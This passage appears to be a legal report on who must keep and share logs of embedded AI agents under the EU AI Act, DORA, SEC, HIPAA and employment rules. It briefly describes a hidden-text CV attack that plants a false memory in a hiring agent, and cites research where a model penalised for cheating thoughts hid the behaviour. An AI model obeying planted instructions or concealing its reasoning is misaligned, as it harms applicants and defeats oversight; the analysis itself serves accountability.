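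Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit log for 180 days by default, which is just short of this six-month minimum because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. An organisation that relied on that log for a high-risk use would have to extend the retention period. Agent 365 keeps traces for 30 days, which would be far too short.

Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, much longer than they must keep logs. Years after an incident, an investigator might therefore find documentation of how an agent was meant to work but no logs of what it did.

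Article 21 lets an authority that gives reasons obtain a provider's documentation and see the logs the provider controls. It doesn't give customers or affected people the same right. Under Article 77, a body that enforces discrimination law can request material through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. A large company that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

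### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These sections contain all the articles on logging and retention, so as of December 2026 no vendor or customer has to keep an agent's logs under them.

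The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers all units of the same type and model, so a vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could sell the same agent to new customers in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

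Few embedded agents will stay the same for long, which limits the value of this concession. But the amendment doesn't list the changes that count as significant, so a vendor could argue that replacing one rented model with another leaves the design unchanged, even if the new model makes different decisions.

### A refund agent and a hiring agent

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not refund decisions. This could change if the retailer's platform also used the agent to assess shoppers' creditworthiness for instalment plans. As it stands, the Act would not require anyone to log the €1,800 payment, even after December 2027.

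By contrast, suppose a software company embeds an agent in its recruitment platform to read job applications, score them and send the best to a recruiter. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The agent may be high-risk even if the recruiter makes the final choice. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can still be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

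The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as converting applications into a standard format, but not systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so the recruitment company would have the provider's duties and the employer would have the deployer's. If the agent rejected someone on 14 February 2028, each company would have to keep the logs under its control until at least 14 August 2028.

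General-purpose office agents are harder to classify because one product may answer customers, draft contracts and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent shortlisting candidates. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents that coordinate a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications and another rank the applicants.

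The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission issued this draft for consultation in May 2026. If the final version keeps this approach, vendors of broad agent platforms will have to either accept the high-risk duties or market their products more narrowly.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 can move the provider's duties to a customer in three ways, the first of which is branding. An employer that puts its own name on a high-risk hiring agent becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. This matters for embedded agents because customers often rename them to match their websites.

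A customer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Writing guidance for the hiring agent in a settings page the vendor designed for that purpose would probably not be a substantial modification. Connecting the agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media might be one if the vendor's original assessment had not allowed for it.

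The third route is a change of purpose. Suppose the retailer tells the refund agent to rank job applicants who email its helpdesk. If the vendor had sold the agent only for customer service, this new use would make the agent high-risk and the retailer its provider. If the vendor had advertised the agent for recruitment, it would already have been high-risk and the vendor would remain responsible.

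The change of purpose could leave nobody with a duty to keep the logs. Once the retailer replaces the helpdesk company as the system's provider, Article 19 no longer binds the helpdesk company. The retailer has the duty instead, but only for logs under its control, and these logs are in the helpdesk company's database. The helpdesk company normally has to cooperate and supply documentation and technical access. It doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious vendor will do.

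A regulator might reject the retailer's claim that it had no logs to keep, because the retailer chose to use the agent in this way. The Act also requires a provider to ensure that its system can log events. But the helpdesk company might have deleted all the logs by the time a regulator asked for them.

### Logs under whose control?

The Act doesn't define "under their control". A sensible test is whether a company can decide to keep or delete the log, wherever the server is. On that reading, the usual arrangements for the hiring agent would work out as follows:

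| Where the logs are | Recruitment platform's duty to keep them | Employer's duty to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| In the platform's database; the employer sees only a dashboard | Yes | Probably none |
| In the platform's database; the employer has exported copies | Yes | Yes, for the copies |
| In the employer's account, where it can set the deletion date | Probably | Yes |
| Only in the employer's own storage | Probably none | Yes |
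| Only with the model provider | Probably none, unless the contract gives the platform control | None |

The employer's legal duty to keep logs grows with its access to them. An employer that never exports a log has nothing to keep, so the duty discourages the more careful practice of downloading every trace. However, deployers must also monitor high-risk systems according to the instructions, which an employer would have trouble doing without logs.

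A contract can remove some of the uncertainty by requiring that the employer promptly receive copies of the logs. On a platform such as Agentforce, the copying would need to be automatic because the export interface returns only sessions from the previous 72 hours.

The last row shows that the Act still allows zero data retention. The model provider doesn't become the provider of the hiring agent just by supplying its model, and the recruitment platform can't keep copies that the model provider never stores.

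### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, because the article is outside the postponed sections. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the duty is formally in force but probably has no systems to apply to before December 2027.

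The Act counts four results as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring agent's unlawful rejection of older applicants would probably fall under the third. The camera refund wouldn't have to be reported, because the agent isn't high-risk and €1,800 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

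The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. If the hiring agent had rejected older applicants in several countries, the two-day limit might apply. A provider can send an incomplete report first, which is useful when it still has to collect logs from other companies.

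Article 73 also bars the provider, during its investigation, from altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. This would stop an engineer from rewriting the hiring agent's prompt to test a theory. It is less clear whether the rule would stop the vendor's software from moving traffic to another model, because routine switching isn't part of an investigation. A vendor would be wise to save the configuration as soon as it suspects an incident.

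If a company builds a high-risk agent on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep all the data the office considers necessary to check compliance. Such an order could require the company to keep logs for more than six months, but it can't restore logs the company has already deleted.

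Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm, not a security breach, triggers Article 73. If an attacker plants a false note in a hiring agent's memory and the vendor finds it before the agent uses it, the vendor has no incident to report, although other vendors could learn from the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe a separate code of practice under which the makers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the code, a company can't reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards, so some evidence has to exist beforehand.

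### Is the Act specific enough for agents?

Pustozerova and colleagues criticise the logging articles for not prescribing fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A hiring agent might search the web for an applicant, save a note about her and pass the note to a second agent that ranks candidates. Its vendor could log only the final score and any errors, and argue that these are the relevant events. A reviewer then couldn't find out where the score came from. Legislators were able to specify fields, as the detailed list for remote biometric identification shows.

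Their second criticism is that six months may be too short when an attacker works slowly. Suppose a dishonest recruitment agency sends a CV on 10 January 2028 with hidden text that makes the hiring agent save a note that the agency's candidates need no further checks. Similar CVs reinforce the note over the spring. The minimum period for the January log ends on 10 July, so if the employer notices the pattern in September, the vendor may already have deleted the log that showed where the note came from.

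Unintended discrimination can take just as long to detect. If the agent passes 30% of men and 25% of women to a recruiter, an employer would need about 1,250 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 applications a month, this would take just over a year. More than half the logs could be gone by then, leaving the employer unable to examine most of the runs behind the gap.

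Six months is only the minimum. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could reasonably expect a vendor to keep logs for longer if its agent has a lasting memory or makes decisions whose effects appear slowly. The weakness is that the vendor first decides what period is appropriate, and may have deleted the logs by the time a regulator disagrees.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log with tool calls and model versions isn't enough when people and AI systems share the work, because a failure may come from how they divided their roles or how a person oversaw the AI. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved 200 rejections but not what information she had or whether she knew she could overrule the agent.

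Existing engineering advice is also only partly useful to companies that rent a model. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* matches the purposes in Article 12 to four practices: logging a model's inputs and outputs, tracking experiments, versioning data and recording how a model was built. The last three mainly help companies that train their own models. A recruitment platform that rents a language model would get little use from them and would need to log its prompts, tools and agent memory instead.

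There is still a good case for leaving most of the detail to standards. Article 12 has to work for exam-scoring software and medical devices as well as agents, and a log field essential for one may be meaningless for another. Legislation is also slow, and the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, became law only in 2024. OpenTelemetry renamed one of its main fields for AI models in 2025, so a legal list of such fields could have been out of date before anyone had to follow it.

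So far, though, the standards haven't supplied the missing detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The logging drafts discussed earlier don't specifically require records of tool calls or memory writes. A better compromise would be for the law to list a few types of event that agents must log, including tool calls, memory changes and delegation, and for standards to define the format. The Act already takes roughly this approach to remote biometric identification.

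### Brokers

US securities law requires records of transactions and communications but does not mention AI in these requirements. Suppose a brokerage uses an AI agent embedded in its client-messaging software to answer clients and place orders. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 requires a record of each order, including its terms, the account, the time the firm received it, and the people responsible for the account or for entering the order. The rule has no field for an AI agent, so the firm would have to add one to show which orders the agent placed.

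SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep order records and business communications for three years, and certain ledgers for six. An AI agent's messages to clients would count as communications. The rule doesn't list the agent's full prompts or reasoning traces, so a firm might have a complete record of a mistaken trade without being able to explain why the agent made it.

Rule 17a-4 is much stricter than the AI Act about how a firm stores electronic records. The firm must use either write-once storage or, since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original record.

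The rule also avoids the uncertainty about control, because the brokerage remains responsible for its required records even if a software company stores them. The software company generally has to give the SEC a written undertaking to cooperate with access to those records.

### Banks and payment services

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains responsible for complying. Its contract must require the supplier to help during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. A bank that bought the helpdesk platform would therefore start with stronger contractual rights than the retailer.

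A technical regulation under DORA requires financial firms to log events including access, changes to systems and network activity. Firms must protect the logs against tampering, detect logging failures and synchronise their clocks with a reliable source. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so each firm chooses one based on its risks and the reason for logging the event.

DORA probably applies to the payment service in the camera refund. If the service is a licensed EU payment institution, it should have corrected the clock that recorded the payment four seconds too early. EU payment law also requires such institutions to keep appropriate records for at least five years. The payment record would then be kept longer than any helpdesk platform's default retention period, though it would show only where the money went. The retailer also has to keep its bookkeeping records. In Germany,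 it must keep the documents behind each accounting entry for eight years.

### Hospitals

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires audit controls, which are mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. The rule applies to hospitals and insurers, and also directly to vendors that handle this information for them. If an agent in a hospital's messaging platform handles health information, both the hospital and the platform vendor therefore have duties under the rule.

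The HIPAA Security Rule requires a unique identifier for each user, so a hospital would find it hard to justify an agent that signs in with a nurse's account. The rule doesn't list the fields an audit log must contain or set a retention period for the logs themselves. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to policies and other required documentation, though companies often assume that it also covers every raw audit log.

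The hospital does have to keep a record of certain disclosures of patient information for six years. If the agent emailed a patient's test results to a stranger, the patient could later ask for an account of the disclosure. The hospital would have to state the date, the recipient, what information was sent and why. These details are similar to what the shopper needs to know about her refund, and the hospital can provide them without keeping the agent's entire trace.

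### Employers

Employment law in the United States already sets a longer retention period for the hiring agent's records than the AI Act will. Federal rules require private employers of a certain size to keep applications and other hiring records for one year and to keep relevant records until the end of the case if an applicant files a discrimination charge.

California's civil rights regulations set a longer period. Since 1 October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for the employer. The definition seems broad enough to cover the CV, the agent's score and the employer's instructions, and perhaps the prompts and tool results. An employer that uses the same hiring agent in Berlin and Los Angeles could therefore have to keep records eight times as long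 in Los Angeles as in Berlin.

The California regulation also partly addresses the argument for standards. Its broad definition makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss an input as irrelevant, although it doesn't prescribe a log format or mention tool calls. The drawback is that an employer can't easily tell whether it has kept everything, particularly when some of the data never leaves the vendor's systems.

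### Official guidance on agents

Some bodies recommend agent logs without requiring them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. Doing so would fill much of the gap that Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 leave. NIST's security controls for agents are unfinished but could eventually do something similar for federal agencies.

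Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations log and monitor their agents, with priority for riskier activities such as financial transactions. It would therefore cover the refund agent, which the AI Act's logging rules probably leave out. The framework is voluntary, so a retailer that ignored it would face no penalty under it.

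| Rule | Who must keep records | Which records | Retention period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs under their control | Appropriate to the purpose; at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same, where under their control | The same | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
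| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality-management documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | None set; reports due within 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally applies; little or no effect before December 2027 |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Orders, business communications, ledgers | Three or six years, depending on the record | In force |
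| DORA and its technical regulation | EU financial firms | Access, system changes, network activity, incidents | Chosen by the firm for its logs | In force |
| EU payment law | Licensed payment institutions | Appropriate records of their payment business | At least five years | In force |
| HIPAA Security and Privacy Rules | US healthcare organisations and their vendors | System activity; certain disclosures | None set for raw logs; six years for documentation and disclosures | In force |
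| US federal employment rules | Private employers above a size threshold | Applications and hiring records | One year, or until a discrimination case ends | In force |
| California civil rights regulations | Employers and other covered bodies | Data from automated decision systems | Four years | In force |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokerage firms | Prompts, outputs, model versions, agents' actions | None set | Guidance |
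| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that use agents | Agents' activity, with priority for riskier actions | None set | Voluntary |

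## Vendor confidentiality and the customer's access to logs

Retention laws require some vendors to keep their logs, but most of these laws give only regulators the right to request them. If the retailer asks for the full trace of the €1,800 refund, the helpdesk company may reply that parts of it are confidential. That will be true of some parts, but the case for secrecy is much weaker for others.

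### What vendors want to keep secret

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor's system prompt can meet this test. A helpdesk company, for example, may have spent months testing the wording of its prompt. If the prompt were disclosed, a competitor could copy it in seconds and an attacker could search it for weaknesses.

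However, a prompt can also cause an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025 after a change to its system prompt. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, and Anthropic publishes those of its Claude apps. A helpdesk company that rents its models has more to lose from publishing its prompt, which is a larger share of what it sells, so it could reasonably withhold most of the text. It has a much weaker case for hiding the fact that the prompt changed at 13:40, or the one new line about reusing payment details. The retailer needs that line to understand the mistake, and a competitor would gain little from it.

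Orchestration code is the software around the model, which assembles each input and carries out the tool calls. A rival with the source code could rebuild much of the product, which justifies keeping it from customers. But a reviewer mostly needs to know what the code did during the run. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that might fail to fix a bug because the orchestration code didn't show it every error message. In the refund run, the orchestration code might have cut the email thread to its last ten messages and dropped one in which the shopper corrected her account number. The vendor can list the dropped messages without revealing the source code.

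Vendors have a stronger case for keeping security rules secret. Suppose the vendor's fraud filter ignores refunds below €2,000 if the account number has been in the thread for more than 30 days. A fraudster who learned this would plant an account number and wait more than 30 days before requesting a refund. Since every retailer on the platform would be at risk, the vendor can justify hiding the thresholds even from an honest customer, whose staff might leak them. It can still disclose that the filter ran, which version ran and that the refund passed. Once the vendor has replaced the rule, it has much less reason to hide the old one.

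The vendor also has to protect other customers' data, but the trace of one retailer's run shouldn't contain any. If the camera refund's trace includes another retailer's order, the vendor should black out that order's details and tell the retailer about the mix-up, because it may explain the wrong account number.

### Hidden reasoning traces

The helpdesk company may be unable to provide the reasoning trace because it never received a readable copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted access to their models' traces in 2025, according to their developer documentation at the time.

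OpenAI charged for the text its reasoning models wrote while thinking but didn't return it. Developers could request a summary, and they could also receive the reasoning as an encrypted block, which their software sent back with the next request so the model could continue from it. This let customers with zero data retention use the models over several steps. Anthropic returned the full reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for the Claude 4 models it returned a summary written by a different model, along with the full reasoning in encrypted form. Google offered summaries for Gemini and encrypted "thought signatures" that software could pass back. A vendor that runs a model with published weights on its own servers can read all of the reasoning.

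When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it explained why it was withholding the model's reasoning traces from customers. One reason was competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the traces. Another was that OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of bad intentions, which works only if it doesn't train the model to make them presentable. Later research supports this concern. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. If every customer read the traces, a provider would be under pressure to tidy them up, which would make them less useful as evidence.

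These are good reasons not to release traces in bulk, but they hardly apply to the trace of a single refund. A rival would need many thousands of traces to train a model. Showing one to an investigator who has agreed to keep it confidential would put little pressure on the provider to tidy up the rest. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually lack traces because companies consider them sensitive. Their proposal to keep full logs for investigators would include traces.

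The encrypted blocks could make this practical. The helpdesk company could store the block with the run's other records, and the model provider could open it later if it still had the key. But providers designed these blocks to continue a conversation, so a vendor can't count on a provider to open one in a dispute.

Without the provider's help, the reviewer has only the summary. The full trace might read, "The order says 0932 but the March message says 4471, so use 4471," while the summary reads, "Checked the customer's payment details." Even a full trace may not match the process that produced the payment, and a summary also omits details that another model left out.

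### What identifiers reveal to other companies

The identifiers that link records across companies can disclose how a vendor's product works. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe three leaks in the May 2026 version of their auditing architecture. A trace identifier that stays the same across calls reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain reveals every earlier participant, and the parent references reveal the workflow's structure. They add that companies already use this kind of data to profile accounts and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

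In the refund case, the payment service would learn that the helpdesk company uses a triage agent and a separate refund agent. After a few months, it could also see when the company added a third agent and which retailers' refunds needed the most calls. This information would be valuable if the payment service were building its own helpdesk product.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the delegation chain with an opaque identifier where the request leaves the company. The vendor could treat the trace and parent identifiers in the same way:

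```
Inside the helpdesk company:  trace T-5521, parent ins-1
                              manager-17 -> triage-agent -> refund-agent
Sent to the payment service:  ref 7f3a-c219
```

The helpdesk company keeps the table that connects `7f3a-c219` to the full entry. If it uses a new value for every call, the payment service can't link calls from the same run. The company would also have to remove the agents' names from the access token, because the nested `act` claims contain the same chain.

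The drawback is that the retailer can no longer match the payment to the email without the helpdesk company, which may be the other side in the dispute. If the company loses the table, or says it has, the retailer cannot match them at all. The company could reduce this risk by sending the retailer a copy of each entry as it is created. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose encrypting the identifiers for a chosen auditor, who could then join the records without the company's help.

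Even if a transparency log contains only hashes, each entry shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. A competitor who could tell which entries came from the helpdesk company could estimate its traffic by counting them.

### Confidentiality in the AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A recruitment platform could use this agreement to obtain version information about a model it rents. The employer that uses the platform isn't a party to the agreement and gains no rights from it. Under a recital, suppliers don't have to compromise their trade secrets, but the Act doesn't explain how to decide when a secret outweighs the provider's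 need. Like the Act's logging duties, this requirement doesn't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover the refund agent.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. A vendor therefore has little excuse for citing secrecy to refuse a regulator's request. But the regulator generally can't share a hiring agent's prompt with the employer using the agent.

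### A secret algorithm and a phone contract

The leading EU judgment on trade secrets and automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that trade secrecy excused it from explaining more than it already had, although the information it had given her suggested that her credit was very good.

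The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In a case like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies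 should consult the authority.

The right belongs to the person whose data the company used, so the shopper could invoke it but the retailer couldn't. It covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A job applicant whom an agent rejected without human involvement would have a strong case. The shopper's case is weaker because the agent granted her refund and then sent it to the wrong place. For her to succeed, a court would have to treat the choice of account as a decision about her.

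If she succeeded, she would get a plain explanation rather than the trace. She would normally request the explanation from the retailer, which is responsible for how it uses her data but can't see the procedure it would have to explain. The retailer would therefore need a contract that requires the helpdesk company to supply the explanation.

### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, gives courts a stronger way to obtain evidence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between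 them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault.

Suppose a photo-printing shop uses an embedded agent that permanently deletes a customer's family photos. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The European Union explains in the recitals that this can include new documents the vendor has to compile from its existing data. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable way, so handing over a million lines of raw logs might not be enough.

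A trade secret doesn't automatically block disclosure. A court can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing, or order a redacted version. If the vendor fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut that presumption. The same presumption can apply if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act's logging rules could therefore matter in private lawsuits once they take effect.

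The shopper who lost €1,800 can't use the directive because it excludes purely financial loss, which is a serious gap for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. The retailer can't use the directive either, because it compensates only natural persons. Discrimination by itself doesn't count as compensable damage, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other law.

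The directive also doesn't harmonise the rules for obtaining evidence from third parties or before a trial. If the customer sued only the vendor, national law would determine whether she could get the model provider's records. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by June, national drafts already differed on the scope of disclosure.

A retailer that puts its own name on an agent counts as a manufacturer and could become the defendant. It would have to disclose the evidence at its disposal, but much of what it needed for its defence might be in the vendor's database.

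In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have let courts order evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, but it withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the rules to be brought back in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The rules probably wouldn't have helped with the camera refund anyway, since the agent isn't high-risk. A retailer that sues its vendor therefore depends on national procedure. US courts usually give each side broad access to the other's documents, while German courts order much less disclosure.

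### Do the Data Act's export rights cover logs?

The Data Act gives rights to business customers as well as consumers. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 2025, and they cover software as a service that meets the Act's definition of a data processing service. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) summarises the definition as on-demand access to configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources with minimal management effort. A typical helpdesk platform probably meets this definition.

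The retailer can export its input and output data, together with metadata that its use of the service generated directly or indirectly. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), which isn't binding, doesn't mention logs when it explains the term "exportable data". The Act's wording seems broad enough to include the shopper's email, the agent's reply, and the time and arguments of each tool call. The retailer's refund limits would probably count as "digital assets", which include configuration settings that the retailer has a right to use.

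Under recital 82 of the Act, exportable data excludes the provider's trade secrets and security data whose export would expose the service to attack. The helpdesk company could therefore withhold its standing prompt and fraud rules. Reasoning traces are harder to classify, because the retailer's use generated them but the model provider may regard them as secret. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the contract must list every category of exportable data and any exclusions for trade secrets. The retailer can therefore check before signing whether the list includes tool calls.

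Timing is a bigger problem because the export right exists to help customers switch providers or move their data in-house. The retailer might have to start leaving the platform to get the trace of one refund. The Act's export rules also don't require the vendor to create logs or keep them until the customer leaves.

The Act's rules on unfair terms could help a customer that stays with its vendor. They cover terms on data access that one business imposes on another, even in a contract mainly about something else. Such a term isn't binding if it grossly deviates from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith. The Act also presumes a term to be unfair if it prevents a business from getting a copy of data it provided or generated.

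The retailer could argue that it generated the agent's tool calls, because the agent used the retailer's credential and money. The vendor would answer that its software generated them. The retailer seems to have the better argument for the tool calls, though not for the prompt. These rules apply to contracts signed after 12 September 2025, and will apply to some older ones from September 2027. The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025, so a retailer should check the current text before relying on it. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up the proposed changes.

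### What the contract should say

Since these laws give the retailer so little, its access to the logs depends mainly on its contract. Standard contracts favour the vendor. *Agentic AI*, a February 2026 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the customer usually bears the risk of what an agent does. Vendors commonly provide their software "as is" and tell customers not to rely on its output, which for an agent includes its actions. They may promise to cover some copyright claims, but rarely claims by people the agent has harmed. They also exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid.

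If the retailer pays €3,000 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most €36,000, the value of 20 camera refunds. The prompt edit at 13:40 could have caused more than €36,000 in misdirected refunds in one afternoon.

Clifford Chance adds that older contracts often give the customer no right to see logs or decision traces, or to get the supplier's help in an investigation, even though the customer has to explain the agent's actions to regulators and courts. The firm doesn't count or quote contracts, and law firms benefit when clients renegotiate. But Intercom's published terms, which make the customer responsible for the agent's actions, fit its description. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* says that most clauses written for AI assume a person will decide what to do with the output, whereas with an agent the person may find out only after it has acted.

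A retailer could ask for the following terms:

| Term | What to ask for | How it would help with the camera refund |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An automatic daily copy of every tool call, with arguments and results | Shows that the agent itself supplied the account ending in 4471 |
| Changes | The exact model name and a fingerprint of the prompt in each record; notice before the vendor adds a new model | Reveals that the prompt changed before the refund |
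| Preservation | No deletion of affected runs once the retailer reports an incident, and the same request to the vendor's suppliers | Keeps the full model input while the companies investigate |
| Audit | Access for an independent examiner to the unredacted record after a serious incident | Lets somebody outside the vendor read the prompt |
| Cooperation | A named contact, and answers within ten working days | Helps the retailer explain the mistake to the shopper |

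A vendor that moves traffic between models every hour can't give a month's notice of each switch, so it should record the model's name each time and give advance notice only of models it hasn't used before. It could also pass on the warnings that model providers give. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

Many vendors offer a SOC 2 report, an accountant's assessment of their security controls, instead of letting customers audit them. Such a report might confirm that the helpdesk company reviews changes to its prompts, but it wouldn't mention the edit at 13:40.

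Most negotiated contracts are confidential, so little public evidence shows what terms vendors will accept. Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to obtain audit and explainability rights in high-value or bespoke deals, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. It expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, which is what happened with cloud software. Vendors that serve EU banks may already have accepted such terms because of DORA, so a retailer could ask them for the same.

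The features vendors build into their products are firmer evidence of what they accept. Salesforce lets customers see the model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft requires tool arguments from agents in its store. A small retailer will probably get further by choosing a platform with these features than by negotiating. If it can negotiate only one term, automatic export is the most useful, because it gives the retailer the records before any dispute begins.

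### Ways to share part of a record

A vendor with a good reason to withhold some of the trace can usually share the rest. The simplest method is redaction, in which the helpdesk company blacks out its standing prompt and fraud thresholds. Because the company chooses what to hide, it should mark the length of each gap and give a reason for it. If it gave the retailer a hash of the full record at the time of the run, a court could later check that the redacted copy was made from the original and not from an edited version.

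Tiered access lets some people see more of a log than others. The retailer's support staff might see the agent's actions, while a named investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could also read the prompt. EU law allows a similar arrangement in court cases about the misuse of trade secrets. A judge can restrict who sees a document, but the group must include at least one person from each party, along with the parties' lawyers.

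An independent examiner can read the whole record and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the prompt edit caused the payment. Only one outsider then sees the vendor's secrets. A day of the examiner's time could easily cost more than €1,800, so this option makes more sense when the same mistake affects many refunds.

Escrow means depositing material with a third party, who releases it if an agreed event occurs. Companies have long used it for source code in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For an agent, the vendor's software would have to deposit every new version of the prompt automatically, since a yearly deposit would miss any version replaced before the next one. The contract should also make a serious incident a reason for release and name someone to decide whether one has happened.

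Cryptography can reveal one chosen fact and keep the rest hidden. During the run, the vendor computes a separate hash for each field of the record, or even for each line of the prompt:

`c_i = H(s_i || f_i)`

Here `f_i` is the field and `s_i` is a random value called a salt. The vendor sends the hashes to the retailer straight away. Later it can reveal the one line about payment details along with its salt, and the retailer can recompute the hash to confirm that the line was in the recorded prompt.

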